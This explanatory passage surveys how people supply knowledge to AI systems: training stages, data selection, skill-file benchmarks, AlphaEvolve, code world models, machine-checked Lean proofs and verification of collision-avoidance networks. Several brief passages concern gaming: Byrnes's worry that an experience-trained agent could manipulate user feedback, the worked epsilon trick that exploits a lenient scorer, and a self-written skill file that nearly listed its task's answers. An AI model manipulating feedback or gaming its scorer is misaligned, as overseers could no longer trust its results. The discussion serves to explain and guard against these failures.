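Language models learn from text that people mostly wrote for each other, unlike the facts that Cyc's staff wrote for a machine. Nobody sets a language model's weights by hand, but people wrote or selected most of what shaped them, so learned and hand-supplied knowledge are harder to separate in a language model than in a chess program.

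### What people supply at each stage

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, a network works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that came next. The loss is in bits, as in the epiplexity estimates, so a token given a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits and a token given one half adds 1. People wrote most of this text without meaning to teach a machine. Developers filter it by removing duplicates and spam, and often use a small classifier to discard pages that don't resemble examples of good text.

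A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on example answers, called demonstrations. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors write demonstrations and rank the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on the demonstrations and rankings, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

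To use the rankings, developers train a second network to give each answer a score $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of players. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

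Some of the labels can come from written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a model choose which of two answers fit them better. These choices replaced people's labels about harmful answers. Such a principle looks like one of MYCIN's rules, but the finished model doesn't look it up. The principle influences the labels, which in turn influence the model's weights during training.

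The last source is graded tasks. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One common method gives attempt $i$, with mark $R_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every mark equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. As with MENACE's beads, the machine makes its own moves while people decide what counts as success. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pretrained model that was trained on graded tasks without first being given demonstrations. Its accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

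### Choosing the data

A person can change a model a great deal just by choosing which existing texts to train it on. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, each with worked reasoning written by another model. They picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and trained copies of the same model on different selections. On a competition with 30 problems, the copy trained on the chosen 1,000 solved 15, one trained on a random 1,000 solved 11, and one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. With so few problems, luck may explain part of the difference. The examples probably drew out abilities the model had acquired in pretraining, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics.

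Selecting the training text can also keep a model from acquiring an ability. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons and trained models from scratch on the remaining text. The models lacked this knowledge but did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted learning it through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant text. The choice of text can also change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training text, which cut its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

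The filtering had one clear limit. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it.

### Weights, prompts and notes

A language model can draw on knowledge in its weights, which are the same in every conversation, and in its prompt, which is the text it is currently given, including the user's instructions and any documents. The prompt does not change the weights. An agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, can also save notes and read them during a later task.

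Whether reading a prompt counts as learning under Dietterich's test depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the network alone, the prompt is only an input, and the network would have given the same answer to it before. If the system includes the conversation, a user who types in a fact has taught it something, like the user who told the Prolog database that Homer is a man. The fact is then both hand-supplied and learned, though the system keeps it only until the conversation ends. A model can also generalise from a prompt. Given the pairs (3, 10), (5, 16) and (8, 25), it can infer that the rule is probably "triple the number and add one" and answer 34 for 11. This resembles what ID3 does, because nobody stated the rule and the pairs do not strictly imply it.

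Saved notes fit Scott's definition of learning best, because they are a record of experience that the agent itself can retrieve and interpret. Under Tom Mitchell's definition, they count as learning only if the agent's performance improves, and often it doesn't. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a gem-combining game in which an agent tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. The agent then wrote itself instructions that ruled out all fusions above the lowest level, including ones it had never tried. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), agents also accumulated memories and reflections that didn't reliably change how they played.

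Notes can go out of date too. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on a task after a change had made their earlier experience misleading. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a history of the earlier task written by the researchers succeeded 88% of the time when the history showed the agent checking its result, and 58% when it did not. Most of the benefit therefore came from the checking, which the agents copied.

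Notes have a practical advantage over weights because, as *Forage V2* (2026) points out, people can read and criticise notes, and a different model can use them.

### Models that keep learning after release

Most developers fix a model's weights before they release it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines continual learning, by contrast, as learning from "a stream of changing data rather than a fixed dataset". The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training makes the model worse at what it learned earlier. The toy chess program has the same problem on a small scale because every position uses the same mobility weight, so fitting that weight to a new position can make the scores of old positions less accurate.

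In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write study notes on a passage, train on them, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. With training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly, barely more than with no training. After it learned from graded attempts to write more useful notes, it answered 47.0% correctly. But as it studied more passages one after another, it did worse on the earlier ones.

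*Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, updates its code-suggestion model's weights several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accept. In its simplified example, a person sets the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model should show a suggestion only when $p$ is above 0.25. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

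Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". They also argue that an agent's knowledge will always need updating because the world is so much more complex than any agent. That is a good reason to want continual learning, but it doesn't show that their method will work in a large language model.

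### SkillsBench

Skill files add hand-supplied knowledge to a learned system. A skill file contains written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents attached. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if it looks useful. A skill file resembles a set of MYCIN rules in ordinary English, but the program that reads it is a trained network and may ignore or misread it.

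In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these skill files help. They ran agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields with no skill files, with files curated by people, and with files the agent wrote for itself, and graded the results with automatic tests. Across seven combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to files and tools), the human-curated files raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. In the five combinations also tested with self-written files, those files lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points compared with using none.

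The latest version of the paper, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Human-curated files now raise the average from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The fields have changed as well:

| Field | Gain (points) | Human-curated files | No files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
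| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most where the training text contains little about the procedure. In one task, agents had to find which river stations had floods. Agents without a skill file improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. Agents with a skill file, which named the distribution that US government hydrologists use for this purpose and included the code to fit it, passed 68.5% of the time.

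Tasks with up to three files gained 18 or 19 points, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The human-curated files lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they set out an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

Self-written files did worse than in the first version. Li and colleagues tested three combinations, which scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower with these files than with no files. But the procedure had changed, because an agent now wrote the files in one session and a fresh agent had to find and use them in another. In 10 of 12 runs that the team inspected, the second agent never opened the files, so their contents cannot have caused those failures. In other runs the contents did matter. One file stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agents that relied on it submitted a mass a thousand times too small or too large (the team later changed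 that task's test to accept this reading). The best self-written file came close to listing the answers for its own task.

The benchmark also favours the human-curated files. Reviewers rejected tasks on which files made no measurable difference, and the team chose files from the top quarter for quality. The 16.6 points therefore measure what good files can do on suitable tasks.

### Finding the right file

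In ordinary use, an agent has to find a relevant file among many. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made 84 SkillsBench tasks gradually more realistic, using a collection of about 34,000 public skill files. Claude Opus 4.6 had these pass rates:

| Files available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Human-curated, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4% |
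| Human-curated, with a free choice | 51.2% |
| Human-curated, mixed with distracting files | 43.5% |
| The whole collection, including the human-curated files | 40.1% |
| The whole collection, without the human-curated files | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the last collection than with no files. Even when Claude had all the right files and no others, it opened the full set in only 49% of runs. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) adds that an agent can pick the right file and still fail, because it may use the file superficially or get stuck on something else.

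Liu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by letting the agent attempt the task first and then rewrite the files it had found. With the human-curated files in the collection, Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without those files, rewriting did not help Claude (37.9% compared with 38.4%). The agent could reorganise knowledge that people had supplied, but it seldom made up for knowledge that was missing.

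### Files that machines write and then test

Later researchers had agents try out their skill files and revise them based on the results. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model wrote a skill file and another invented tests for its results. When a file passed the invented tests, the system tried it on the benchmark's real, hidden tests, up to five times per task, and received only a pass or fail result. The first drafts did about as well as no file, but the finished ones scored 71.1%, compared with 53.5% for human-curated files.

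This comparison favors the revised files, because the people who wrote the curated files got no such feedback from the hidden tests. Still, when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude's revised files to six other models, each model gained between 35 and 44 points on the same tasks, so the files did contain something of general use.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Skill∞* by revising files on practice tasks before testing them on 83 SkillsBench tasks. They also let the agent rewrite its instructions for revising files. Overall, the revised files scored 60.7% and the human-curated files scored 56.4%. The human-curated files still did better in natural science (67.1% to 57.1%) and cybersecurity (68.6% to 51.4%).

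Repeated attempts can make a lucky success look like an improvement. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Evolve Where It Matters*. Their method labels each instruction in a file as followed, ignored or irrelevant in a given run, so the agent can tell a wrong instruction from one it overlooked. On 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first drafts, revision by this method solved 24, and the finished files solved an average of 22 in three further runs. An older method appeared to solve 17, but its files averaged only 7.3 on the reruns, hardly more than the 7.0 of the unrevised drafts.

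| Pass rate (%) | No files | Human-curated | Machine's first draft | Machine-revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of three combinations | 41.9 | 62.8 | 31.6 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 53.5 | 32.0 | 71.1 |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 60.7 |
| Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 44.8 | – | 40.2 | 67.8 |

The rows use different models and slightly different tasks, so only comparisons within a row mean much. First drafts are close to useless in all four rows. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), by contrast, self-created files beat having none, though they stayed below the human-written ones. Revision against a test reverses the original finding on average, but not on every task. *SkillEvolver* (2026) compared its revised files with human-curated ones task by task and counted 24 wins, 38 ties and 21 losses. The losses tended to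 come in fields with specialised notation or conventions.

Ashby would have recognised this pattern, in which a language model easily generates instructions and selection makes them good. In these experiments people still supplied the means of selection, which was the benchmark's automatic tests of whether each file worked. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks that a program can mark reliably.

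### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, think AI should depend far less on what people already know. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted that agents would become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience".

Silver and Sutton argued that imitating people can reproduce human abilities but cannot produce new discoveries, and that useful human data is running out in mathematics, programming and science. Human ratings also limit a system, because a rater who judges a plan by reading it will reward what already looks good, and the system cannot discover a better plan that the rater underrates. They wanted rewards to come from consequences instead. For example, someone would judge a cake recipe by eating the cake. They also pointed out that a system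 trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and could have moved beyond them only by making predictions and testing them against the world.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $5 billion. Physics World quotes Silver as saying that giving a machine existing human knowledge leaves open "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

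Some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree and believe language models can still go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The best argument on their side predates Silver and Sutton's essay. In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky observed that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Its author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page token by token has to factorise the product. Finzi and colleagues relied on the same asymmetry when they put the final chess position before the moves. So, at least in principle, a model trained on human text isn't limited to the ability of the people who wrote it.

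Steven Byrnes accepted that experience is powerful but questioned who decides what counts as success. Silver and Sutton had proposed that a user's feedback should adjust the reward. Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025) that a capable agent trained this way could do best by manipulating the feedback. Wiener had raised a similar worry about war machines that learn to win on points.

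Two mathematical proofs from 2026 provide a test of both positions. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it that month. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

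No human text contained either proof, so a system that starts from human text can go beyond what people know. That refutes the strong version of Silver and Sutton's claim. The weaker version could still be true, because companies now train their models on graded problems as well as text. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The two proofs do not show how much each kind of training contributed.

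These results do make it harder to argue that AI has to abandon human knowledge, as AlphaZero did by training without human games. Mathematicians supplied the definitions, the earlier theorems and the conjectures. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. Nobody has produced comparable mathematics with a system that began without human text. In a field such as medicine or politics, where results take years and people disagree about what counts as a good one, a system trained through graded practice or Silver and Sutton's streams of experience would have no proof checker to learn from.

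## Programs and proofs written by learned models

A language model can write a program or a formal proof that exists outside the network's weights. No person wrote it, so it isn't hand-supplied. In most of the systems described so far, people supplied the readable parts and training produced the parts that are hard to read. A program written by a model comes from a learned source but has the form of hand-written code, so people can read, run and test it without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

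### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models for the variation in Ashby's scheme of variation and selection. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes a function called `evaluate` that gives any version of the program a score. The system then repeats a loop:

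1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the person has supplied.
3. A language model proposes changes, each consisting of a piece of the existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the changes and runs `evaluate` on the new program. Cheap tests can come first, so that only promising programs reach the expensive ones.
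5. It stores the new program and its scores. The database favours high scorers but keeps a variety of approaches, so that later rounds don't all start from the same idea.

The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 arrangement of blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and uses complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years among methods that can be nested like this. An earlier DeepMind program had reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 as the current record, now also achieved without complex numbers, and 47 as an open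 problem.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that adjusts the coefficients of a candidate method to reduce its error. It improved that program through 15 rounds of changes, and the improved program found this method. The method can be verified without trusting the program that found it. A method of this kind is correct if its coefficients satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, all of which a short script can check.

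Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its forerunner FunSearch, which DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve changes files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of suggestions.

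Selection will find whatever the scorer rewards, including its mistakes. Suppose the task is to compute both $a_1b_1$ and $a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$ with as few multiplications as possible, where multiplying by a fixed constant is free. An exact method needs three. A program could instead compute

$$P = a_1b_1, \qquad Q = (a_1 + \varepsilon a_2)(b_1 + \varepsilon b_2)$$

and return $P$ and $(Q-P)/\varepsilon$, which equals $a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 + \varepsilon a_2b_2$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and the numbers 2, 3 and 4, 5, it returns 8 and 22.015, where the right answers are 8 and 22. A scorer that forgives small rounding errors would credit this program with a record of two multiplications. Novikov and colleagues closed this loophole by rounding every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. Here, $\varepsilon$ would become 0 and the trick would fail.

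Much of the human work therefore goes into the scorer. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method can't be used when no program can score the results, such as when each one needs an experiment done by hand.

### Code world models

MuZero learned a substitute for the rules of a game and kept it in its weights. A code world model is a program that does the same job in readable form. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, work out the position after each move and report the result. Automatic tests compared the program with every step of the recorded games, and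 the model revised its code when a test failed. Connect Four took an average of two calls to the model, and a new variant of chess took about five. A hand-written Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to run 1,000 simulations per move.

The researchers played this combination against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly, with the same rules and records. They used ten games, four of them invented for the study so that the model could not have met them in training. The combination did at least as well in nine. Its results in seven of the games, with 200 matches each, were:

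| Game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (new) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

A player who failed to produce a legal move forfeited the game, and neither side got a list of legal moves. The backgammon and chess results show that Gemini often couldn't follow the rules. Having the rules as code is a real advantage in that respect, but these results are little help in judging who plays better. Connect Four is better evidence because nearly all of those games ended in a win on the board. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar Connect Four result, 29 wins to 1 against the same model choosing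 moves directly.

Passing the tests did not guarantee a good program. The backgammon code passed every test from the recorded games and correctly predicted more than 99.9% of 10,000 new steps. Yet search using this code lost 185 of 200 games to the same search using the true rules, although Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good. The tests compared positions, observations, rewards and legal moves, so a program with the wrong dice probabilities might have passed them. In gin rummy, the model failed to capture the rules in 500 attempts. Search using its code still beat Gemini, which forfeited almost every game, but this search forfeited 94% of its games against search using the true rules.

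### Machine-checked proof

Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover all of them. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. A very short example is:

```
theorem modus_ponens (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. The proof is `h p`, which applies the implication `h` to the fact `p`. The kernel confirms that the result is a proof of Q. It would reject `p` alone, because that proves only P.

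Anyone who wants to rely on the theorem has to understand the statement and trust the kernel, but it doesn't matter whether a person, a language model or a random-number generator wrote `h p`. This is a much stronger position than that of someone using a trained chess network, because no comparable check exists for the network's weights. The kernel is ordinary hand-written code, so it can have bugs, and Lean has had some. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

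### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 depends on a statement that people had already written. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding it to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which assigns a complex number to every complex number $s$ except 1:

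$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the last part were only that the real part of $s$ is at most 1, the kernel would accept a proof of something mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century, so someone has to read this line carefully. It helps that the people who wrote the statement had no part in the proof.

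The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading one line a second without stopping would need 201 days to finish it. A formal proof of the four-colour theorem from 2005 has about 60,000 lines, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes. One independent checker, con-leche, accepted Alpöge's whole proof in just over three minutes.

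Verification involved more than running a checker, because code can compile without errors and still prove the wrong thing if its author misstated the hypothesis or assumed something unproved. Head Topics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's version and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day after its release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the communities ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, including con-leche, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

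On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code. Volunteers had already tried deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but this removed at most about 8%. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across file boundaries and then repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. An ordinary computer can build the compact version in one or two hours, while the original took a powerful machine 21 hours. Rewriting this much is safe because the same checkers can test the new version against the same statement. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version and found no errors.

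A correct proof can still leave people without an explanation. Only one file in the original proof contained comments. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein has outlined the argument in 15 steps, and others have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that AI did much of the work on these accounts and that no person has fully reviewed them.

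The same article describes an extension of the result that the organisation Axiom Math announced on 29 November. Its Lean code takes three published theorems as extra axioms. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so a person has to check that these three match the published theorems.

### Verified software

A theorem can also describe what a program does. For example, it might state that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size when it runs as a single thread. It would not cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and a program that satisfies it could still give wrong answers.

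The company Theorem has used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on formal proof and to verify the translations. Its report, *lf-lean*, says that models did 97% of them without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken almost three person-years by hand. The original text served as the specification, the statement of what the result must satisfy, so nobody had to write one.

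Most software has no such original, and a specification can differ from what its author wanted. Suppose a person asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers but specifies only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a model could easily prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A similar omission in the specification of an encryption library might be harder to spot.

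Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake of this kind in the hand-checked part of a project. The mistake made a theorem weaker than the company's paper claimed, but Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The company found most of the project's problems only after it built a tool that made the material easier to review. The verification also uncovered a real bug.

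Specifications can also differ from the code that people run. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its design exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that all three match. A person has to review the Lean statements by hand. The Lean theorem covers a slow verifier, not the faster C++ one meant for everyday use. The case for the C++ verifier rests on tests, in which the two verifiers agreed on every proof.

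## Finding and fixing faults in written and learned systems

Nobody can check a trained chess network the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, but researchers have proved some facts about much smaller networks. The best-studied ones generate advice for aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Engineers have built systems for this task from hand-written rules, from a computed table and from trained networks, so it is a good task for comparing how easily people can check each kind.

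### Three designs for avoiding collisions

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose rules engineers wrote by hand. TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. If they are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, they have 30 seconds. TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend when this time falls below a threshold and the aircraft are also too close in height. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) gives time thresholds of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude.

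*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the intended successor to the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS. Engineers write a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome. A computer then works backward from possible collisions, much as minimax works backward from the end of a game, and stores the expected penalty for each piece of advice in a table.

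Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and any alert, necessary or not, carries a penalty of 10. In one situation the chance of a collision is 3% without an alert and 0.4% with one. The expected penalty is 30 for staying silent and 10 + 4 = 14 for alerting, so the table selects the alert. If the chance without an alert were only 1%, the expected penalty for silence would be 10, still compared with 14 for alerting, and the table would select silence. People chose the penalties, and a computer calculated both decisions from them.

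ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that its lookup table took up 2 gigabytes, and that a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers of equal size, and about 13,000 weights.

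An inspector can look up any entry in the table, but the networks also produce advice for all the situations between the entries. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, because it cannot rule out a fault in a situation nobody simulated.

### Proving facts about a network

A hidden unit in these networks is on when its weighted sum is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear formulas, which are easy to analyse. The difficulty is that 300 units can be on or off in about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations.

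A network with one input, $x$, and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. The first unit computes $\max(0, x)$, the second computes $\max(0, -x)$, and the output is the first minus the second. Checking three cases shows that the output cannot exceed 1 for any of the infinitely many values of $x$ between −1 and 1. If $x$ is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, only the second is on and the output is $-(-x) = x$, which is below zero. If $x$ is zero, so is the output.

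Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that avoids going through every combination. It looks for an input that would break the property being checked. It starts with values that may violate the on-or-off rule for some units, then corrects them a few at a time. It treats "on" and "off" as separate cases only for a unit it has corrected five times. Splitting about 10% of the units this way was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the property holds.

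They tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Holds | Fails | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties, combined) | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 |
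| Six properties, each about a single network | 1 each | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 failures were acceptable, and the mistake was in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining failure was a real fault, an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. But retraining changes the network's weights, which invalidates the earlier proofs about that network. Repeating them can be slow. The first property took about 110 hours of computing, and one of the single-network properties took 50.

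Reluplex could also check whether small changes in the inputs would alter the advice. For one position, no change of up to 0.025 in each input altered it, but some change of up to 0.05 did. The team could prove such a guarantee for all inputs at once only on small networks. They did not prove that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft fly.

Nine years later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call network verification an open problem. The competition compared 13 tools on shared tasks. The benchmarks still include networks for ACAS Xu, alongside image classifiers. A typical task is to check one property of one network, such as whether small changes to a particular picture can change the label the network gives it.

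Rounding can also make verification results disagree. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds numbers, so an input close to a boundary can violate a property in one calculation and satisfy it in the other. Earlier competitions accepted small violations, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample proves another tool wrong only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even this verdict depends on the software and processor they use.

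VGG-16, one of the larger benchmark networks, has about 138 million weights, roughly one twenty-thousandth as many as *Kimi K3*. Apart from speed, language models are difficult because nobody has a formula for "this answer is harmful", whereas "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can easily be written as limits on five numbers.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

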